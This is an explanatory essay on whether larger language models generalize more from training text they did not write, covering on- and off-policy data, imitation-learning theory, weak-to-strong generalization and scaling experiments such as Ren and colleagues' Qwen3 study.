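# Do larger language models generalize more from behavior they did not produce?

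## What the question means and what would answer it

Large language models learn much of their behavior from text they did not write. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to continue documents written by people. Developers then train it further on example answers from human experts, outputs of other models, and outputs of its own earlier versions. Larger models do better than smaller ones at nearly everything, so we would expect them to learn more from this material too. The question is whether size helps more when a model trains on other authors' text than when it trains on its own outputs.

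### How training changes a model's probabilities

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, the formula from which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, start:

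$$P_\theta(\text{answer}) = P_\theta(y_1 \text{ after } x) \times P_\theta(y_2 \text{ after } x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P_\theta(y_n \text{ after } x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, and the *y*s are the tokens of the answer in order, each with a probability that depends on everything before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model gives that answer 36% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36). Researchers call a model seen this way a "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action in each situation. θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion.

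In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer pairs each prompt with a finished answer and adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the probability of every token in that answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a token changes the model a lot if the model gave it little probability, and barely changes the model if it was already expected.

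In reinforcement learning (RL), the model receives only prompts and writes its own answers. A grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks the result. RL usually gives one score for a whole answer, whereas SFT gives a target for every token.

### Who wrote the training text

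Data are on-policy when they are generated by the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from any other distribution. Zhao and colleagues organize their survey of the field around this distinction. They separate it from the older one between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed or still growing. The distinction is also independent of the training algorithm. SFT usually uses off-policy data, but *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that keeps the ordinary SFT objective while repeatedly sampling new answers from the current model.

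A narrower term, off-model, covers off-policy data that a different model wrote. The usual sources then sort as follows.

| Author of the training text | On- or off-policy | Off-model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, at the current update | On-policy | No |
| The same model under a different prompt | Off-policy | No |
| An older version of the same model | Off-policy (stale) | No |
| People | Off-policy | No, since no model wrote it |
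| A stronger model | Off-policy | Yes |
| A weaker model | Off-policy | Yes |

The row on prompts can matter a good deal. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a LessWrong post, reports a test in which models answered questions under an instruction to talk like a pirate. The researchers then trained each model on its own pirate answers with the instruction removed. These data were off-policy, because the model would rarely have produced such text without the instruction. The training still did little or no harm, except on a benchmark that directly penalizes pirate style. Training the same models on ordinary chat answers from other models often cut their mathematics scores substantially. When an experiment finds harm from "off-policy data", the harm may therefore come from another model's way of reasoning.

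Text that a model did not produce can also be more or less similar to what it would write. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mind the Gap* for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. On problems the model could solve unaided, its own correct answers had an average log-probability of −83, compared with −184 for the dataset's reference solutions (closer to zero means more probable). When the model failed, the researchers showed it the reference solution and asked it to solve the problem again in its own words. These retold answers averaged −259, compared with −281 for the reference solutions to the same problems. Each score is a sum over the whole answer, so length may account for part of the difference, and the problems in the retold group were harder.

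A model's own samples soon stop being on-policy, because each update changes the model's probabilities and earlier samples then come from an older version. Such samples are called stale, and their staleness is the number of updates since the version that produced them. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on its own unaltered samples, and the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate (the size of each update step). A tentative explanation is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's exact probabilities, so the first few updates change the model, and after that it is training on text from an earlier version.

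In on-policy distillation, the student (the model being trained) writes the text, and a teacher model grades each token by the probability it would have given that token. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, a version with several specialist teachers has spread across the leading systems of 2026, with more than ten teachers for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The data are on-policy because the student wrote the text, but the grades come from another model. Who writes the text and who grades it are separate choices, so a comparison that changes both cannot show which one caused a difference in the results.

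### What "generalize more" can mean

At least four different claims go under this phrase, and a larger model could do better on one and worse on another.

The most familiar meaning of "generalize more" is a larger gain on unseen tasks, as when a student trained on mathematics improves at programming. Another is less damage to skills the student already had. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of SFT with RL measure only this retention of old skills. In their own experiments, training on long worked solutions to mathematics problems improved the stronger models' reasoning in other fields, but the same training made those models more willing to answer harmful requests.

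The phrase can also refer to the spread of a trait, meaning a disposition such as honesty or flattery that shows across many situations. Researchers then measure how far from the training examples the disposition still appears. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changed behavior on tests close to those documents. On tests of the model acting as an agent, however, the results were indistinguishable from those with no extra training.

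A model tolerates stale data well if it learns nearly as much from samples many updates old as from fresh ones. This tolerance reflects how efficiently the model learns more than how broadly it generalizes.

### The self-other gap

For any of these outcomes, the comparison that bears on the question is the self-other gap:

$$D(N) = G(N, \text{own data}) - G(N, \text{other data})$$

*N* is the model's size, and *G* is its gain on held-out tests, which use problems absent from the training data. A positive *D* means that a model of that size gains more from training on its own outputs than on outputs from another source. The claim that larger models are especially good at learning from others' outputs means that *D* shrinks as *N* grows.

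An invented example shows why both columns are necessary. Suppose two models train on each kind of data and their scores rise by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Own data | Other data | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | +8 | +5 | 3 |
| Large model | +14 | +11 | 3 |

The large model gains six points more than the small one from both its own data and other data, so *D* stays at 3. A researcher who ran only the "other data" column would see the gain rise from 5 to 11 and might conclude that large models are especially good at learning from others. If the large model had gained 13 from other data, *D* would have fallen to 1, and size would have helped with other data in particular. If it had gained 8, *D* would have doubled to 6, even though the gain from other data would still have risen. That gain rises with size in all three cases, so telling them apart requires both columns.

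Differences and ratios can also lead to different conclusions. In the table, other data produce 63% of the own-data gain for the small model and 79% for the large one, so there is an advantage of size when measured by ratio but none when measured by difference. Neither scale is wrong, but a researcher should pick one before looking at the results. If each of the four gains has an independent standard error of one point, the change in *D* has a standard error of two points, so a fall from 3 to 1 could easily be noise.

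*G* has to be a gain over the model's own starting score, but studies have not always measured it that way. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran an earlier comparison of teachers on five mathematics benchmarks and added the students' scores from before training. In most configurations, training had made the student worse, so the earlier comparison had largely ranked teachers by how much they harmed their students. *D* can be negative as well. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* reports that fresh samples from the model are not always the better training data for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on static preference data.

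Holding all else equal is hard when small and large models train on their own data. Training a model on its own unselected samples doesn't change it, on average, at the first step, because the samples already follow its probabilities. The model learns from its samples only after the developer selects or scores them, for instance by keeping only the correct answers. A small model solves fewer and easier problems, so its dataset differs from a large model's in quantity and difficulty. Even the 7B model in *Mind the Gap* solved 28,752 of 48,006 problems unaided, with ten tries at each.

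One remedy is to keep only the problems that every author solved. Kajitsuka and colleagues object that this discards the correct answers that only the stronger teacher could supply, and in their tests the advantage of stronger teachers came mostly from those extra answers. Their objection is sound for a developer choosing a teacher, but the filter is still useful for measuring *D* because it isolates authorship. It does leave out the hard problems where outside help might be most useful.

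The training method must stay fixed too. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) note that the usual comparison of SFT with RL changes the objective, feedback density and optimization procedure as well as who wrote the text. They instead have the same teacher grade every token in both conditions and vary who wrote the answers. Their student models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiments measure *D* for small models but don't show how it changes with size.

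### What else changes with size

The most awkward confound comes from using one fixed teacher, because changing the student's size then also changes its strength relative to the teacher. If a 7B model teaches students from 1B to 70B, the small students learn from a stronger model and the large ones from a weaker one. The comparison that Kajitsuka and colleagues reran had this confound, with a 3B teacher and students up to 32B. When the student is stronger, it can outperform the teacher whose labels it trained on, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. Ren and colleagues trained students from 1.7B to 14B on answers from a 32B model, so the students were all smaller than the teacher, but the gap still narrowed as the students grew.

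The distance between student and teacher also affects learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's elaborate chains of thought. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found a related pattern across 25 pairings of student and teacher. Their 0.5B student reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3B teacher but only 37.7% with a 14B one, while their 14B student's accuracy rose from 77.7% with a 0.5B teacher to 87.3% with a 14B one. These students wrote their own text and the teacher only graded it, so on-policy data do not remove the problem. Using the same teacher for every student keeps the text constant but changes the teacher's relative strength, while using larger teachers for larger students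 changes the text. A convincing study would therefore need to test a grid of student and teacher sizes.

Model size is also correlated with the quality of pretraining. Bao and colleagues call parameter count a confounded measure because it is also a proxy for the amount of data and computation. It can be misleading in comparisons across model families. Ren and colleagues trained two models on worked solutions to an arithmetic game. Qwen3-14B rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on a mathematics benchmark, while the larger but weaker InternLM2.5-20B went from 53.7% to 54.5%. Comparisons within one family are safer, though they track general capability rather than parameter count itself.

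The last of the main confounds is the learning rate. In pretraining, the best rate falls as models grow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) fits a law to models from 50 to 400 million parameters, which implies that the best rate roughly halves over that range. In fine-tuning, the best rate seems to depend less on model size. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) swept learning rates over nine models and found the same optimum from 0.6B to 32B parameters for LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For full fine-tuning, the optimum fell only slightly with size, if at all. However, large models were the first to fail when the rate was too high. At three times the LoRA optimum, none of the 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs beat the same model before fine-tuning.

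A badly chosen learning rate can easily hide a self-other gap. When Piskorz and colleagues raised the rate fivefold, their students' average score on unrelated benchmarks fell by 11 to 14 points, whereas at the lower rate it changed by at most 1.3 points. At either rate, the choice of author and loss function together changed the score by less than three points. If a single rate suits the small student but is too high for the large one, the large student will appear to forget more, whoever wrote its data. Tuning the rate separately for every combination of size and source would rule this out, but it would multiply the number of training runs, which is already at least four.

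## What theory predicts about size and borrowed data

Theory gives some idea of how the self-other gap should change with size. The closest theory predates large language models and concerns imitation learning, in which a learner copies what an expert does in each situation, such as how a person steers a car. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. SFT on someone else's answers is then the simplest form of imitation learning, called behavior cloning.

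### How small errors add up

Behavior cloning trains the learner only in situations that the expert reached. Suppose that in those situations the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, and that an answer takes *T* steps. After its first error, the learner may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. A first error at step *t* then costs up to *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps gives at most

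$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon (T-1) + \cdots + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the length. If the errors cluster at the start of the answer, where each one costs most, the total can reach ε*T*². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this as the general bound, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

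If the learner instead errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its average loss over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards. The argument compares a run in which the learner takes the first few steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the learner takes one more step before the expert takes over. The two runs differ only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, so each extra step by the learner adds at most *u*ε on average. If the loss is the number of disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1 and the total is at most ε*T*. If a single wrong action ruins everything after it, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

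The learner needs the expert's advice in the situations it reaches itself to get a low error rate there. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that provides this advice. It first trains the learner on the expert's runs. The learner then acts, the expert marks what it would have done at each step, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. Similarly, in on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher grades each token. "Own data" in this theory therefore means the learner's text with the expert's corrections. The theory does not cover a model that trains on its own answers without a teacher.

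For an answer of 100 steps, take a small model with ε = 1% and a large one with ε = 0.1%. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula from an example by Kääriäinen. It corresponds to a sequence in which one slip turns all later outputs from right to wrong, until another slip turns them back:

$$\text{expected mistakes} = \frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

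| Expected wrong steps out of 100 | Small model, ε = 0.01 | Large model, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε on the expert's situations, worst case (ε*T*²) | 100 | 10 |
| Error rate ε on the expert's situations, Kääriäinen's example | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| Error rate ε on the learner's own situations, *u* = 1 (ε*T*) | 1 | 0.1 |

The self-other gap, measured as a difference in wrong steps, shrinks as the model grows, from 99 to 9.9 in the worst case and from 27.7 to 4.6 in Kääriäinen's example. But the ratio of wrong steps with borrowed data to wrong steps with the model's own data stays at 100 in the worst case. In Kääriäinen's example it rises from about 29 to 47, because the small model's mistakes are already leveling off towards half of all steps.

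This is the theory's clearest prediction that large models lose less by learning from others, and it depends on two assumptions. Neither bound contains model size, so size matters only if it lowers ε, and the first assumption in the table is that it does so equally in both kinds of situation. The second is that answers stay the same length. Developers tend to give larger models longer tasks, and at 316 steps the large model's worst case is again 100 wrong steps.

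### When the penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from demonstrations need not carry the quadratic penalty. Their main result has four conditions:

- Training minimizes the logarithmic loss, as SFT does.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
- The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same situation.
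- Some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, a condition known as realizability.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *J* is the average total reward, *R* the most reward that one answer can earn, *n* the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of different policies the learner could end up with. Length does not appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and one point for a correct final answer, the learner falls at most 0.014 points short of the expert, whether answers have 100 steps or 10,000. If the task instead pays up to one point per step, *R* equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows linearly.

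The proof considers whole answers instead of single steps. The learner and a deterministic expert write the same thing until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in an answer is the same whichever one is writing. Training with logarithmic loss on complete demonstrations reduces that chance in proportion to 1/*n*. The older bound still holds for a learner with a given ε, but here training limits the chance of making any error at all, so errors have little opportunity to compound.

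Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the learner, letting it act and consult the expert cannot improve this guarantee. So when the four conditions hold, theory gives no general reason to expect a self-other gap at any model size.

The first two conditions fit language models well, but the other two are doubtful. A teacher that samples its tokens is not deterministic. For such teachers, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√*n*, and when there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length. This limit also applies to learners that act for themselves, so it makes learning harder without creating a gap between them and learners that imitate demonstrations.

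Size most directly affects realizability, because a small student may be unable to represent a powerful teacher. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed cases where this happens and next-token training finds a model much worse than the best one available. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions over whole answers. The trained model's error can exceed the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the answer's length. If the student's best achievable error is 0.0001 and answers run to 1,000 tokens, training may produce an error on the order of 0.1.

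An experiment by Foster and colleagues is consistent with this. When the learner had the same architecture as the expert, longer runs did not worsen its performance in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the expert network became more complex as the sequences grew.

A larger student is more likely to be able to represent its teacher, so this error should fall with size. However, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the same barrier applies to every objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those in methods like DAgger, so training on the student's own text does not avoid it. Their result therefore supports a general benefit of size but does not determine the gap.

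Foster and colleagues describe one contrived two-step task in which a hard-to-represent expert creates a gap between cloning and learning by acting. The expert's first step is very complicated, but its second easily repairs any mistake made in the first. A cloner has to learn the complicated step, whereas a learner that acts for itself can skip it and learn the repair. If complicated experts are easier for larger models to copy, the gap in such tasks would shrink with size, though this inference goes beyond the theorem.

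A gap can also come from noise in the teacher's demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, with noisy experts, a variant of on-policy distillation has only a polynomial dependence on length. This variant beat behavior cloning in experiments on synthetic and natural-language tasks. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites an exponential separation between offline and on-policy learning when the learner knows how the expert's actions are corrupted. Making the student larger does not remove the noise from the teacher's text, so this gap could persist at every size.

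### Learning from a weaker teacher

All of these bounds measure how close the student comes to the expert, which is the wrong goal if the student is the stronger model. After Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could outperform a GPT-2-level model whose labels it had trained on, theorists asked when a student must do better than its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, answered with an inequality:

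$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between student and teacher}$$

Both errors are mean squared distances from the truth. The disagreement, called the misfit, is the mean squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's.

Suppose two questions are equally common and the right answer to both is 3. The teacher answers 2 and 6, so its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The student must give the same answer to both questions, and 4 fits the teacher's answers best. Its disagreement with the teacher, measured the same way, is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. Its own error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement (5 − 4).

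The proof is geometric, with each possible set of answers represented as a point. The points available to the student must form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also available. Training picks the available point nearest the teacher. From that point, the directions to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

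The inequality assumes squared loss, a convex set of options that includes the truth, and enough data for the student to find the best fit exactly. Convexity holds if the developer trains only the model's last linear layer, but it may not hold when all the weights change. If the truth lies slightly outside the student's options, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to the square root of the squared distance between them. For a squared distance of 0.01, that term is on the order of 0.1, which could easily exceed the gain.

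*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the inequality to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It also replaced the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

The student in the example beats its teacher because it is too simple to copy the teacher's mistakes. A student flexible enough to fit both labels would not have disagreed with the teacher, so it would have had no guaranteed gain. A student benefits from being able to express the truth but not the teacher's errors, and a larger model does not necessarily meet that condition. In experiments with few samples, Charikar and colleagues found that the less expressive of two models learned the better representation, which in effect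 made it the stronger one.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) addresses size more directly and drops the convexity assumption. It shows that when models have many more parameters than the task requires, enlarging the student can bring it closer to the average of the teachers compatible with it. Individual teachers' quirks partly cancel in that average.

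In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain how a student can correct its teacher in classification. They distinguish pseudolabel correction, where the student is right on inputs the teacher got wrong, from coverage expansion, where it does well on inputs the teacher never labeled. In their example, the teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and gain nothing. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together.

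The student can correct the teacher's mistakes because many mislabeled reviews have neighboring texts (paraphrases) that the teacher labels correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can copy a mistake only by also getting the paraphrases wrong, which raises its training loss. The theorem therefore assumes that the mislabeled inputs have enough correctly labeled neighbors, which Lang and colleagues call expansion, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same label.

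| Reviews | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs | Student's error where the teacher gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the teacher's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. On unlabeled reviews, it did much better than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time.

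Larger pretrained models plausibly represent better which texts belong together, and that would let them learn more from a weak teacher's labels. But theories of learning from a weak teacher compare the student only with its teacher, so they don't predict whether a model generalizes differently from its own behavior than from behavior it did not produce.

### When the student improves faster than its teacher

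A scaling law describes how fast error falls as data or model size grows, usually as a power such as *n*^−γ for *n* examples. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when a student's error can fall faster, with a larger exponent γ, than the error of the teacher that labels its data.

They used a random-feature model, in which a fixed random layer turns each input into a list of features and training adjusts only the weights on those features. A penalty called ridge regularization discourages large weights. The model's size is its number of features, or width. The teacher trains on *n* true labels, and the student trains only on the teacher's labels for new inputs.

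Whether a wider student helps depends on why the teacher errs. Some of the teacher's error is variance, which comes from fitting the noise in its training sample. The rest is bias, which comes from having too few features or too strong a penalty to fit the true function.

If variance dominates, a student with the right width and penalty can always improve on the teacher's scaling law. With unlimited teacher labels, this student must be narrower than its teacher, because having fewer features keeps the noise out. If bias dominates, a student can improve on the scaling law only in some settings, and it must be wider than its teacher. If the teacher has the best width and penalty, no student can improve on its exponent.

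A student can improve greatly on its teacher when the strength of the *k*th feature falls as 1/*k*² and the target is moderately smooth (α = 2 and *r* = ½ in the notation of Wu and colleagues). If the teacher has noisy labels, at least *n* features and almost no penalty, its error never falls, however much data it gets. By their formulas, a student with about *n*^1/3 features can reach the best possible rate, *n*^−2/3, at which ten times as much data divides the student's error by about 4.6.

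Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide student. If training stops at the right moment, the student's error can be on the order of the square of the teacher's, for instance 0.01 when the teacher's is 0.1. Under their equations, the student can't do better than this. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher, including its mistakes.

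This is consistent with the finding that no student can improve on an optimally tuned teacher. Oliveira and Paquette's teacher has unlimited data and errs only because it is narrow, whereas Wu and colleagues also optimize the teacher's width. The quadratic result for networks with the common ReLU activation rests on a statistical approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked in simulations but did not prove.

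In both models, a larger student benefits only if something stops it from fitting the teacher's errors. Strong model collapse, a related theory about mixing synthetic data into training, even includes cases in which the synthetic data harms larger models more. An experiment that trains students of every size for the same number of steps could therefore show an apparent effect of size that is due to when training stopped.

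### Why larger models keep what they rarely see

The most direct argument for an effect of size concerns pretraining, where people wrote nearly all the text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model can fail to learn a rare task, even with unlimited data and the capacity to perform it, because common tasks take up the available parameters first.

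They start with a simplified model that learns many regression tasks at once through a shared layer with room for a fixed number of features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. The best model of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that in each task the features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features uses all four for the common task, and a model with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature. More training does not change this. In the researchers' runs with 32 tasks, training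 up to ten times longer did not lower the loss.

Wider models also retain more of what they learn from one rare example until the next appears. Once a model has learned the common tasks well, they produce only weak updates, so what it learned from the rare example survives. In a narrow model, the common tasks still have errors left to reduce, and their updates overwrite the rare task before it appears again. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for a while and then supplying the missed examples all at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. Longer intervals hurt models of every width, but narrow ones far more.

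They then pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition, into the ordinary text. The tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens as symbols and appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies. They also did better on symbol pairs they had never seen, so they had learned more of the underlying rule.

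Measurements of the updates supported the explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed the relevant neurons with the direction that would improve the comparison task. The similarity, where 0 means unrelated, was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and below 0.0001 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the small model, ordinary text kept moving the neurons that the task relied on. These experiments cover only two artificial tasks, and the largest model is small by current standards.

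The mechanism's implications for the self-other gap depend on where rare patterns occur. Other people's text probably contains more of them than a model's own samples do, since a model seldom writes what it has not learned. If so, size would help more with borrowed text, and the gap would shrink as models grow. Huang and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train any model on its own outputs. Fine-tuning may also differ from pretraining, since a small set of similar examples leaves fewer common tasks to compete with the rare ones. Huang and colleagues also suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. A developer who repeats the rare examples often enough might then get much of the benefit from a small model.

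## Same borrowed data, students of different sizes

Most experiments on size train students of different sizes on the same text. They can show whether larger students gain more from text they did not produce, but not whether the gap between training on their own text and training on others' text changes with size. In mathematics, the gain grows with size, often steeply. In other areas, the pattern is less regular and depends on how long the students train and what kind of text they get.

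### One teacher, four students

Ren and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. Their students were four Qwen3 base models, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat. They learned from 20,480 math problems with answers by a teacher model, Qwen3-32B. Each answer had a long chain of thought, in which the teacher tries approaches, checks them and backtracks, followed by a short, clean solution. The researchers used a program to check the final results and kept only correct answers. Every student went through the set eight times, for a total of 640 updates, at the same learning rate.

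| Score before → after training, in percent | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 5.7 → 5.0 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 58.9 → 56.2 | 70.8 → 86.2 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 77.8 → 95.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.1 → 7.0 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 14.3 → 9.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 63.3 |
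| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 61.8 → 74.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.0 → 33.7 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 41.8 → 59.4 | 50.8 → 69.4 | 50.5 → 71.3 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

The 14B student improved on every test, including those unrelated to mathematics. Ren and colleagues describe the 1.7B student's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, but in their figures it gained 12 points on MMLU-Pro and 18 on HaluEval. The HaluEval gain is less impressive than it looks, because guessing on the test's yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, and the student went from below that to slightly above it.

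The effect of size is clearest in competition mathematics, where scores changed by −0.7, 19.7, 35.7 and 51.3 points, from the smallest student to the largest. On the science test, however, the 4B student gained slightly more than the 14B one. The untrained 4B model scored 14.6% on that test, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of the 4B student's gain probably came from learning to finish its answers, which averaged 12,700 tokens before training, compared with 1,000 for the untrained 14B model.

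Larger students also start from higher scores, but results from a second family of models, Qwen2.5, suggest that something else helps them learn more. Before training, the 7B and 14B models were almost level on MATH500 (66.7% and 65.7%) and on AIME24 (7.7% and 8.0%). After the same training, the 7B model scored 25.0% on AIME24 and the 14B model 51.0%. In programming, the 7B model rose from 15.7% to 24.3% and the 14B model from 17.6% to 45.1%.

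### Copying the length before the method

The 14B student got much worse before it got better. After 20 updates, its programming score had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%, while its average answer had grown from 765 tokens to 14,600. By update 80 its score had exceeded the starting level, and by the end it reached 55.1% with answers of 12,500 tokens. Most of the other benchmarks followed the same pattern, and three runs with different random seeds gave similar results. Ren and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies found that SFT failed to generalize because they stopped training too soon.

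Smaller students took longer to recover. In programming, the 4B and 8B students passed their starting scores only by update 320, and the 1.7B student never did. The apparent effect of size therefore depends on the length of the experiment. After 80 updates, the 14B student was 5.8 points above its starting score and the 8B student was 5.1 points below. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the data help large models and harm medium-sized ones.

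The same dip appears when the amount of data varies. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine chat-trained models from 0.5B to 14B on between 8,000 and 220,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45% after 8,000 examples but was well above its starting point after 16,000. The 1.5B model needed 32,000 examples to slightly exceed its starting point. The two models with the weakest results never recovered. Even with all 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B went from 14% to 11% and Gemma 3 1B from 24% to 15%.

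More examples also meant more updates in this design, so Luo and colleagues could not tell which of the two caused the recovery. Ren and colleagues separated them for Qwen3-14B by fixing the number of updates at 640 and the batch size at 32. Repetition helped more than variety, with eight passes through 2,500 examples giving 61.7% on AIME24 and one pass through 20,000 examples giving 48.0%. But the 1.7B student also had eight passes through its data, so a lack of repetition can't be the whole reason it failed.

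In both studies, students quickly picked up the look of long reasoning. Luo and colleagues checked answers for reflection, such as "wait" followed by a second look at a step. Across the Qwen models, the share of answers with reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after 8,000 examples. In the 1.5B and 3B models, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without reflection.

Larger students became more concise later in training, while the smallest mostly stayed long-winded. At the end of training, Ren and colleagues' 14B student used 5,300 tokens per MATH500 problem and their 1.7B student used 16,800. On AIME24 the 1.7B student averaged 29,900 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many of its answers must have been cut off before reaching a result. On one number theory problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three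 numbers, until it ran out of space. Ren and colleagues note a similar pattern in the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, where the 1.5B model tends to write longer answers than the 7B and 14B models.

They also compared the probabilities that the trained 14B and 1.7B students gave to 11 long answers from the training set, about 122,000 tokens in total. The 14B student gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Its largest advantages were often on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of direction. The 1.7B student seems to have learned the calculations better than the decisions about when to check or start again. Since the comparison used only trained models, some of the difference may have existed before training.

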